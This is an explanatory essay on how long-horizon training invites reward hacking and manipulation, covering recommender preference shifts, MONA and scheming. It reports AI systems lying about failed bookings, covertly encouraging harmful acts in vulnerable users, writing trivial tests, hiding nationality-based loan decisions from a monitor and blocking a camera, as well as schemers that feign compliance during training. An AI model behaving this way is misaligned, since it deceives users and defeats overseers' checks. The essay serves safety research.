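Across document editing, programming and mathematics, they report 18.5% better task performance and 46.3% more interactivity than the best baselines. The first figure is an average of relative gains from low starting points. The best baseline was the original model instructed to ask questions. The version with the highest mathematics score raised the share of correct answers from that baseline's 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11% to 13%. Some gain in interactivity was to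 be expected, since the training reward included a similar rating.

In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent was 10.4% lower with the new model than with the original. Ratings of the original model fell in the later turns, while ratings of the new one rose. These results support the method as a whole, but participants didn't try a model trained on the same reward with w = 0, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead.

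The new model also asked questions when it didn't need to. On a separate test, it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90% for the original model, though it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. Some participants complained that it asked them to repeat information they had already given.

### Predicting months from the first week

A language model can simulate two more turns of a conversation, but the operator of an online service may care whether someone is still a customer in several months. If a website shows more advertisements per page, it earns the extra revenue immediately, but annoyed users may take months to leave.

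Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how the audio service Spotify approached this problem. They found that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. For example, suppose a listener has a 40% chance of trying show A and a 20% chance of trying show B. Trying A adds an average of one hour of listening over the next 60 days, while trying B adds four. Recommending A therefore adds an average of 0.4 hours and recommending B adds 0.8, but a system rewarded only for first plays would recommend A.

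Spotify's system makes this calculation by predicting whether the listener will play the show now, how that would change their history with the show, and how much listening such a history usually leads to. In a live experiment, the method increased the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days for the affected users. A larger experiment also found significant improvements across the whole app. Maystre and colleagues write that earlier research systems for news and shopping used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, which correspond to horizons of about 2 and 10 recommendations.

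Predicting a recommendation's effect on listening to one show also makes learning easier. A single recommendation has a tiny effect on someone's total listening over two months, and ordinary variation hides it. The researchers compare this to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifelong health. In their offline tests, focusing on individual shows reduced the data required by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method.

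An early outcome that stands in for a later one is called a surrogate. Doctors may use blood pressure, for example, to judge whether a drug will prevent heart attacks. The simplest version in industry is what *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate", the short-run effect on a metric multiplied by a conversion factor. The surrogate index, which Susan Athey and colleagues formalised, combines several early outcomes. Let S be the early outcomes, X what the company knew about the user beforehand, and Y the long-run outcome. The company first uses historical data to learn the average

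μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

Then it runs a short experiment, calculates μ for every user, and estimates the long-run effect as

average μ with the change − average μ without it.

Suppose that in the historical data, each additional hour of listening in the first week goes with ten additional hours over the following two months. If a new design adds half an hour in the first week, the predicted long-run gain is five hours.

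*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives three conditions for this estimate. First, apart from what X records, nothing that affects users' outcomes may be related to whether they get the old or new design in the experiment. Second, once S and X are known, knowing which design a user had must not help predict Y (surrogacy). Third, the relation between early and late outcomes must be the same in the historical data and the experiment (comparability). *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains surrogacy using price discounts offered to subscribers. The discounts must affect long-run revenue only through early outcomes that the company observes, such as how much subscribers read and pay.

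Surrogacy fails if the new design adds the half hour by starting the next episode automatically, without making anyone more likely to return. It can also fail even when the design affects Y only through the early outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Suppose people with long commutes listen more in both the first week and later months, but the company doesn't know who commutes. Of two people who each listened for three hours, the one with the old design is more likely to be a commuter, because that person listened that long without the new design's encouragement. That person will probably listen more later, so knowing the design still helps to predict Y.

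The historical data also exaggerate the benefit of an extra hour, because commuters account for part of the pattern. If an hour gained through the new design leads to only three later hours, the true gain is 1.5 hours instead of five. In the worst case, known as the "surrogate paradox", a change increases early engagement but causes fewer people to stay.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as requirements that the relation between early and late outcomes stay stable, across treated and untreated users for surrogacy and across data sets for comparability. A value function in reinforcement learning has to meet a similar requirement. Maystre and colleagues compare surrogacy to the assumption that the state contains everything relevant to what follows. A service that observes one week and predicts the rest has a short evaluation window and a long optimisation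 horizon.

Training a system to maximise such a prediction is riskier than using the prediction to evaluate one experiment. If automatic playback raises the predicted value but not the real one, the trained recommender will tend to use it, and early listening will no longer be related to late listening in the same way. The myopic agent that walked into an overvalued closet made the same kind of mistake.

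### When it pays to change the user

Even a perfect prediction of later behaviour can reward the wrong thing, because the system may have changed what users want. Suppose a user watches cooking videos for 5 minutes on every visit. Angry political clips would hold their attention for only 3 minutes the first time, but would give them a taste for such clips, which they would then watch for 8 minutes on every later visit. Over an endless series of visits, the two options are worth

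cooking: 5/(1 − γ),

politics: 3 + 8γ/(1 − γ).

A myopic recommender shows the cooking videos, but one with any γ above 0.4 shows the clips. Measured by viewing time, showing the clips looks like a success, even if every visit is now worse by the user's original tastes. A myopic recommender would show the clips only if they held the user's attention longer from the start. The user's tastes might still change, but the recommender would not be rewarded for changing them.

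*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this incentive with simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle of content, and users engaged more with items that matched their taste better. They gradually shifted their tastes towards what they expected the recommender to offer. In some parts of the circle they chose less randomly, which made high engagement easier to achieve. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another to maximise it over the whole series of interactions.

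They measured engagement with the users' current tastes, then scored the same choices by two other standards, the tastes users had at the start and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations (a rough substitute for having no recommender). They also trained both kinds of recommender on the sum of all three scores, which penalised the recommenders for moving users' tastes away from these two standards.

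| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the highest engagement by moving users to one region of the circle. What they chose there had slightly negative value when measured by their initial tastes. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less strongly, so a short horizon only reduced the problem.

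With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest total across the three scores, 16.05 against 12.90 for the myopic one. Planning ahead helped because the recommender could avoid changing users in ways that would lower its score later. Its total was still 15.52 when the researchers trained it on a model of the users learned only from recorded choices. These gains are partly a result of the test design, since the researchers judged the penalised recommenders on the same scores they used to train them.

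Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a system can earn more reward by changing its users, so the results don't show how often real recommenders change theirs. It is also hard to say which changes are bad. A listener who discovers a podcast through Spotify and follows it for months has changed too, and may be happy about it. A system that kept everyone's tastes fixed would prevent this. Listening time alone can't distinguish a welcome new interest from a habit the listener regrets. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI planned to weight more heavily, has a similar weakness if the chatbot can change what satisfies its users. Liang and colleagues avoided this difficulty because their customers' requirements were fixed before the conversation began.

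### Manipulation within one or two turns

A chatbot can learn to manipulate people even when it is trained over a short horizon. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. The model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because these simulated users rewarded it for doing so.

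In another task, the chatbot had to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. If users had given their ratings on the day of departure, they would have known that the claim was a lie.

In a third task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Later feedback would not have helped, because the researchers assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks and push users towards trying the harmful activity. It earned higher ratings by changing what users did, even though the conversation lasted only two turns. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic but suggest that a model might find the few users for whom it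 is realistic.

They tested this kind of targeting in conversations about personal problems, where only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. An average rating across all users could hide such behaviour just as easily.

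Adding conventional safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter was less likely to catch this tactic.

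Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long horizons improve. They tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They think this was because their training method was weak, so it is unclear whether a longer horizon would have made the chatbot more manipulative.

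## Can short-sighted training prevent harmful long-range plans?

Rewarding a system for eventual outcomes also gives it a reason to interfere with how people judge those outcomes. If it spreads the interference over many steps, each step may look harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that removes the incentive for such multi-step plans, even ones that nobody would notice. The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its next action. An overseer, either a person or another AI system, predicts how useful the action will be in the long run and adds this foresight approval to the reward. The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, as long as the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

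The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the underlying idea in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his essay, describes an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. No other procedure would choose actions that Hugh rates more highly. Christiano noted that Arthur may still miss the best action, because an action can have consequences that Hugh would welcome but can't anticipate.

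### What the agent has a reason to control

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises the expected return,

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

MONA looks for the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward from the task and r_A is the overseer's approval.

The MONA objective looks much like the one-step score r + γV(s′), which many far-sighted learners use. But those learners correct their value estimate V using the rewards they later receive, so if a hack earns reward, V eventually includes that reward. In MONA, the overseer must forecast an action's future value without seeing what the action leads to.

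If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy, for the same reason that the ideal potential made foresight unnecessary. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that in a more practical case, where the approval is the value of the next state under some expert's policy, the trained agent earns at least as much task reward as the expert. Perfect imitation of the expert would only match that reward. Both proofs assume exact values and perfect optimisation.

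The researchers distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In a single-step hack, the agent gets a high reward for an action the designer doesn't want, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In a multi-step hack, the agent gets a high return from an unwanted strategy that has at least two steps that were all needed for that return, though none was enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later collect a reward that the sensor would have blocked.

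MONA targets only multi-step hacks. The blog post *MONA*, which Farquhar, Lindner and Shah wrote about the paper, bases this choice on two assumptions: people can evaluate a single action more easily than a long series of actions, and single-step hacks are usually less dangerous. Over many steps, an agent has more ways to undermine its evaluation and can reach situations too unfamiliar for people to judge.

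Theorem 3.1 of the paper states what the agent has an incentive to control. The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and each state affects a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. In MONA, only the two current rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those rewards and the immediate state that determines them.

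This still leaves the agent with an incentive to win approval by making a bad action look promising. The theorem also holds only if there is no arrow from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see a later state before judging the action, this restores the arrow and the incentive to control that state. The theorem describes what training rewards, not whether the trained agent is itself short-sighted.

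### Easy tests and loan decisions

In two experiments, the researchers used the same step rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, so that only the horizon differed. Both experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Ordinary training also counted the reward for the second step towards the first action, while MONA did not.

The first task was programming. The model read a problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the tests, giving each one 1 point if it was both valid and correct, 0.3 if it was only one of these, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character. The average test score had a tenth of the weight of the code reward. The judge's instructions didn't include checking whether the tests covered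 the whole problem.

Suppose thorough tests score 1 and ten copies of an easy test score 0.9, and the model's code would pass 70% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. Without the length penalty, ordinary training adds 0.1 times the test score to the fraction of tests passed, which gives 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for the thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for the easy ones. MONA leaves out the fraction passed when it rewards the choice of tests, so the thorough tests earn more, 0.1 against 0.09.

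The researchers trained ten agents with each method. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. After about 500 training steps, ordinary training produced clear hacking. On a sorting problem, an agent wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The ordinarily trained agents earned more measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents also tried the hack during training, but they didn't learn it.

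In June 2025, Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research, asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, about a gap in this explanation. Easy tests can be correct, so a judge that looks only at correctness should give them full marks even under MONA. Lindner replied that nothing would then push the agent towards easy tests, and that the model doesn't tend to write them at first. He also thought the judge probably preferred thorough tests somewhat, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team didn't test a judge that scored correctness alone. The result therefore depends partly on the model's initial behaviour and the judge's unstated preferences. MONA removes the extra reward for preparing a hack, but the agent gets more reward for a better first step only if the overseer rates that step higher.

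In the second task, the model summarised an invented loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor, again a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated from 0 to 10 how far the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The summary's reward was minus a tenth of that rating. The decision earned 1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 otherwise. Nationality predicted the label every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A model that relies on cash flow therefore averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per decision, while one that uses nationality can average 1.

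The researchers trained five agents with each method. Under ordinary training, the agents' decisions came to depend on nationality, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers confirmed the dependence by changing only the nationality in each application, which greatly reduced these agents' reward. Agents trained with MONA earned a reward of about 0.4, the most they could earn without using nationality, and the same change hardly affected them.

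The overseer contributed little in this task. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and ordinary training still gave much the same result. The monitor also gave no reward for including useful information in the summary. Lindner told Filan that MONA probably did well anyway because the applications were short and the model could repeat nearly everything relevant. He expected performance to drop with long applications and a limit on the summary's length. The loan experiment therefore provides evidence about the short horizon, but little about whether an overseer can guide an agent through a task that needs planning.

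In both tasks, agents trained in the ordinary way learned to hack even though they received a reward for each step. Step rewards alone don't prevent multi-step hacks if the learner is trained to maximise their sum. Lindner said that "process supervision" often used to imply a short horizon as well, but that it now usually means only step rewards.

### Blocking the camera

In Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want it to push just one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and −0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the agent first pushes one box in front of the camera to block its view, it can get the reward for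 both boxes.

For example, suppose the intended solution takes six steps. The hack takes longer, with the first box going in at step 9 and the second at step 14. Without discounting or approval, the two plans have these values at different horizons:

| Steps of reward counted | One box, as intended | Block the camera and score twice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
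| 13 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 0.94 | 1.86 |

The hack is the better plan only when the horizon is long enough to include the second box. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so an agent with a shorter horizon has no reason to do it.

With a horizon of one step, however, every early move earns −0.01, so the agent has no reason to approach the hole either. The researchers worked out a policy that pushes in just one box and used that policy's value in the next state as the approval. If a move towards the hole leaves the policy five steps from finishing, the move earns −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. A detour towards the camera that leaves it seven steps from finishing earns −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The second box adds nothing to the approval, because the one-box policy would never push it in.

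The agents in the experiments used tables of exactly computed values, which let the researchers vary the horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few steps. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons were safe too. In a real task, the designers wouldn't know how long the shortest hack is.

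The researchers then added random errors to the approval. Agents with a one-step horizon completed the task less often, but a somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without hacking, even when the errors were large. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval. Random errors are a mild test because they don't consistently favour any plan. When Filan raised this point, Lindner agreed that a systematic bias could do more harm, and considered it an open question whether people's biases would lead them to reward preparation for hacks.

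The team also trained neural networks with PPO, ten times with each method. Ordinary training led to hacking, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. In another test, they began with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it out of this habit in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour, so MONA can correct an agent that already hacks as well as keep one from discovering the hack.

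The researchers designed all three tasks to make a hack possible and easy to recognise. In another task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't settle on it, so the experiment was inconclusive.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer could judge an action by trying it out, as Math-Shepherd did for reasoning steps and CollabLLM did for replies. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such methods from MONA, citing Math-Shepherd as one example.

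They tested the problem on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model, which didn't change during training, read each summary and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision was then used as the approval for the summary. The agent still maximised only its immediate reward, but the decisions soon depended on nationality again. Freezing the copy had removed any reason for the agent to cooperate with its later self, but the agent could still raise its reward by influencing the copy.

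This experiment also blurs the boundary between the two kinds of hack. In the original loan experiment, ordinary training first found a hack that worked almost as well when a frozen model made the decision, so it needed little coordination between the two steps. The agent found a better hack that required coordination only later. When the frozen model is the overseer, a plan that needs two steps to work can earn its whole reward in the first step.

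How approval is built therefore matters as much as the short horizon. The researchers describe six ways to build it, roughly from safest to riskiest:

| How the overseer judges an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent may make a bad action look useful |
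| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the final reward | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

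They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised. Their experiments with language models used this kind of approval. The frozen model is an example of the fourth method.

Filan described when a forecast is most dangerous. Suppose an agent proposes an unusual corporate structure. If the overseer can't see how it would make money, they have no reason to approve it. If they see that it would make money through fraud, they will reject it. But if they correctly predict the profits without seeing where they come from, they will approve the first step of the fraud. Lindner thought this would rarely happen to a person who imagines the consequences, but he agreed that it could happen with a prediction market. Traders only have to guess the result, so the price can be right even if nobody explains to the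 overseer how that result will come about.

### Foresight or hindsight?

Liang and colleagues argued for the opposite, hindsight feedback, because their shopping chatbot learned to make false claims that earned high immediate ratings. Those ratings were in effect foresight approval. MONA does not protect against such claims, because the chatbot can mislead the customer in a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight feedback targets a real single-step hack, but they object that it also rewards multi-step hacks, since an agent that can influence the observed outcome earns a better rating for doing so. For future superhuman systems, they consider it safer to use foresight approval and deal with single-step hacks separately. One option is scalable oversight, which gives human judges help, often from other AI systems, with work they couldn't evaluate alone.

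The evidence on both sides is narrow, and neither group tried its method on the other's task. The shopping chatbot's claims couldn't change the simulated facts about a product, so the hindsight rating was hard to corrupt. In the loan experiment with the frozen model, the agent wrote the text the outcome depended on. Hindsight is therefore a reasonable choice when an agent can affect the evidence about the result only by doing the job well. A designer can often check this for a product's features, but it is much harder to check for an agent that works for days on a company's computers and can alter the records people will use to judge it.

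Approaches between the two positions are also possible. In the comments on the blog post, one of the MONA researchers recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This should prevent many simple mistakes, and it seems safe to him because the overseer still doesn't wait for the final outcome.

### A test with a learned overseer

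In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task, and no real overseer could supply such a policy. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval learned from examples. One classifier predicted the probability that the agent would behave as intended, and another predicted the probability that it would hack. An action's approval was the first probability minus the second.

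For comparison, Heath used results that DeepMind had released with its code. The first two columns of the table come from those results, so they aren't an independent repetition of the experiment. The third column shows his best run with learned approval.

| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |
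| Hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The absence of hacking in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because the agent rarely pushed even one box into the hole, and an agent that fails at nearly everything will also fail to hack. Heath's pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, or about 61 episodes if each runs for the full 50 steps. He trained most configurations only once, and all in the same toy world. He acknowledges that longer training might produce either competent behaviour or renewed hacking.

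The design also needs someone to label examples of hacking to train the classifier that predicts it. That is easy when everyone knows that the hack is blocking a camera, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that the overseer wouldn't recognise.

### What the short horizon costs

Even a perfect forecast of the future wouldn't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that designers can detect and correct such tricks more easily than multi-step ones. This practical argument holds only if each step is small enough to judge.

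The designer therefore has to choose what counts as a step, such as a click, a reply or an hour's work. A longer step gives the agent more freedom to find good solutions, but also more opportunity to hide a bad one. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a research task, that might mean judging the agent's approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. The researchers admit that a strongly superhuman system might need very short steps, and that nobody knows how short.

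A designer can also keep the steps short and have the agent judge each action by the rewards of the next few steps plus the overseer's approval of the point it has reached by then. Rewards beyond that cut-off have no direct influence on the action, whereas discounting only reduces their weight. They can still influence it indirectly, because the action is judged partly by the rewards that later actions earn, and those later actions are chosen by looking further ahead, past the first action's cut-off. The researchers call the effects hard to predict.

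A shorter horizon is not always safer. In an example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the first reward happens to point in the right direction and the second in the wrong one. An agent could carry out a multi-step hack by chance in the same way, if each step happens to look best at the time. The researchers think this is much less likely than finding the hack by optimising for it, but they have not proved that it can't happen.

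An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that no overseer foresees. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts, who understood only later how good it was, so an overseer would probably not have rewarded it. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is the best example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously at once and a panel of strong players might have approved it after some thought. He prefers the example of certain opening moves that looked bad to people until they had followed the game about ten moves further.

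Lindner still expects MONA to produce agents that are far better than their overseers, because judging an idea is easier than having it. He often recognises an excellent research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's judgement, then measuring how much stronger than the amateur it becomes. This would show how much ability the method gives up. The published experiments can't show that because their measured reward was wrong by design, so an agent that pursued it less effectively could do the real task better.

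In early 2025, the researchers advised against training the systems of the time with MONA. They thought people could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward before it caused serious harm, and they recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where designers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to avoid detection instead of behaving better. They compared this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Their advice depends on how capable the systems are and how well people can monitor them, and both may have changed since.

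No laboratory appears to have reported training a deployed system with MONA. The optimisation half of MONA is already common in chatbots, since standard RLHF rewards one reply at a time, and Lindner describes it as "kind of MONA already". MONA would be a real change for agents that act over many steps, and an expensive one if people have to judge every step. When a reader of the blog post asked why companies hadn't adopted the method, one of the researchers declined to speculate about their reasons, but pointed out that MONA often lowers the measured reward and that there was little serious reward hacking at the time. He added that the core team had moved on to other work. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their safety team at Google DeepMind now concentrates more on getting its work into production, but this doesn't show that MONA is part of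 that work.

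## Does short-sighted training produce a short-sighted agent?

MONA's incentive theorem does not establish what aims a trained agent acquires. Training responds only to behaviour, and agents with different aims can behave the same way throughout training.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the time horizon of training from that of a model's goals. He defines an "episode" as the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. People usually call a whole game of chess an episode, but for a program that learns chess with γ = 0, Carlsmith's episode is a single move. He calls a goal that concerns anything after the episode a "beyond-episode goal".

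He uses a hypothetical robot from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues to show how such a goal could survive training. The designers train the robot to go to location A, but its goal is to be at B. Training lasts two episodes, and nobody changes the robot during the three episodes that follow. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can then visit B three times. A robot that cares only about the current episode therefore goes to B, and training corrects it. A robot that cares about all five episodes goes to A during training and earns full reward.

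Carlsmith calls a system a "schemer" if it seeks reward during training in order to gain power later. His account assumes that earning high reward protects a system's goals from change, which he treats as a hypothesis to test. In 2023 he knew of no system in which scheming had arisen naturally, but the example shows a limit of short-sighted training. With γ = 0, training discourages a long-range aim if pursuing it means giving up immediate reward, as it does for an agent that gives up the reward of 1 to walk towards the reward of 10. A schemer gives up no reward during training, so it earns as much as an agent without any long-range aim, and training does not discourage its aim.

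### Is approval just reward under another name?

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that training agents on an overseer's approval with γ = 0 would make learning much harder without a clear gain in safety. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the blog post on MONA, defended this kind of training in a long exchange with him.

Ngo pointed out that one can turn any approval function M(s, a) into an ordinary reward:

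r(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. This is the Bellman equation with M in place of the optimal Q-values, solved for the reward. In the walking example, an overseer who reports the true values at γ = 0.9 gives 1 for taking and 6.561, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 for the five steps of the walk. The formula turns the 6.561 into 6.561 − 0.9 × 7.29 = 0. It also gives 0 for the next three steps, 10 for the last one and 1 for taking, which are the original rewards.

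A myopic agent that maximises M and a far-sighted agent that maximises r therefore have the same best actions, and both do better if they can predict the consequences of their actions. Ngo concluded that short-sighted training can produce agents that plan far ahead. Shah agreed, and said he didn't see short-sighted thinking as a major benefit of the method. He also accepted that perfect approval could supply perfect rewards, at least when there are few actions to compare.

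Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence fails if the agent can interfere with its own training. If some action raises the reward at later steps, a far-sighted agent learns to seek it out, while a myopic one has no systematic reason to. He thought basic precautions would keep an agent from finding a way into the training code by chance. Blocking the camera in Camera Dropbox is much simpler interference, and agents with ordinary training did find it. The researchers had, however, designed the task to make that easy.

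Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic outcome optimal, but a small error in approval is unlikely to. In CoastRunners, where the boat circled to collect points, a person judging each manoeuvre would not have approved of the circling. Shah admitted that a person giving rewards would probably have prevented it too, but he claimed that people are better at approving actions than at assigning rewards, and cited the work on COACH. Ngo replied that this holds when the trainer already knows the right behaviour, but that if an agent has to find new strategies, nobody knows in advance what each action is worth.

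They also disagreed about who should forecast the future. Suppose an agent sends an email and nobody can tell yet whether it was good. In ordinary training, the overseer can give a reward of 0 now and another reward when the reply arrives, and the learning algorithm credits the email for the later reward. With γ = 0, the overseer has to judge the email straight away. Ngo thought training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades, because people would first have had to understand the advantages of each move.

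Shah answered that someone has to make the forecast, since nobody can wait 100 years to score an action, and that people can't trust the agent to do it. Ngo accepted that feedback on plans lasting years or decades must rely on predictions in any case. Shah accepted that asking people for approval is a significant handicap when they could specify the right reward instead. He also assumed an overseer more capable than the agent, such as a person helped by other AI systems. He didn't expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary training, if at all, for an agent meant to surpass its overseer.

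To reduce the loss in performance, Shah suggested that the overseer could watch the whole run before scoring each action. Ngo objected that this restores the incentive to manipulate. If a series of actions misleads the overseer about the resulting state, every action in the series earns approval. Shah agreed that an overseer who worries about manipulation over N actions shouldn't wait N actions before scoring. Ngo conceded that his original post had confused scoring an action by its observed consequences with rewarding those consequences when they arrive, and he revised the post. The loan experiment with a frozen model later supported his objection about manipulation, because the hack returned once approval depended on results.

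Ngo argued that even pure foresight may not prevent manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest, reads the predicted propaganda and is swayed by it. An overseer who can't predict in such detail avoids this, but Ngo thought they also couldn't train an agent to build a rocket, because they couldn't tell which bolts it would need months later. This may overstate how much an overseer has to foresee, since they could approve the rocket's overall design first and check the bolts against it when the agent gets to them. Ngo allowed an exception for agents that learn only to copy what the overseer would do, but he doubted that they could compete with other agents.

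By the end, Shah and Ngo both thought they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person and using their organs to save five others, without first comparing outcomes. Ngo thought that judging an unfamiliar strategy means predicting its outcome, and that it is then better to observe the actual outcome. MONA's experiments don't settle this, because none of them required an overseer to judge an unfamiliar strategy.

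### Preparing for words that come later

Language models provide some evidence on how far ahead a system computes when it is trained on a short-sighted objective. In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next token at every position in recorded text, and the loss at each position depends only on that one prediction. Even so, researchers can partly predict tokens beyond the next one from the model's internal state.

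*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model's internal states can contain information that helps with later predictions. In "pre-caching", the model computes information that doesn't help with the current prediction, because it will help with a later one. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the information that helps most now also happens to help later. Pre-caching is possible because later positions can read the internal states from earlier ones, so when the model makes a mistake late in a text, training also adjusts how it computes those earlier states.

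"Myopic training" tests this by preventing the loss at one position from changing the computation at earlier positions. The model can still read the earlier states, but training no longer rewards preparing them for later use. The increase in loss compared with ordinary training, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

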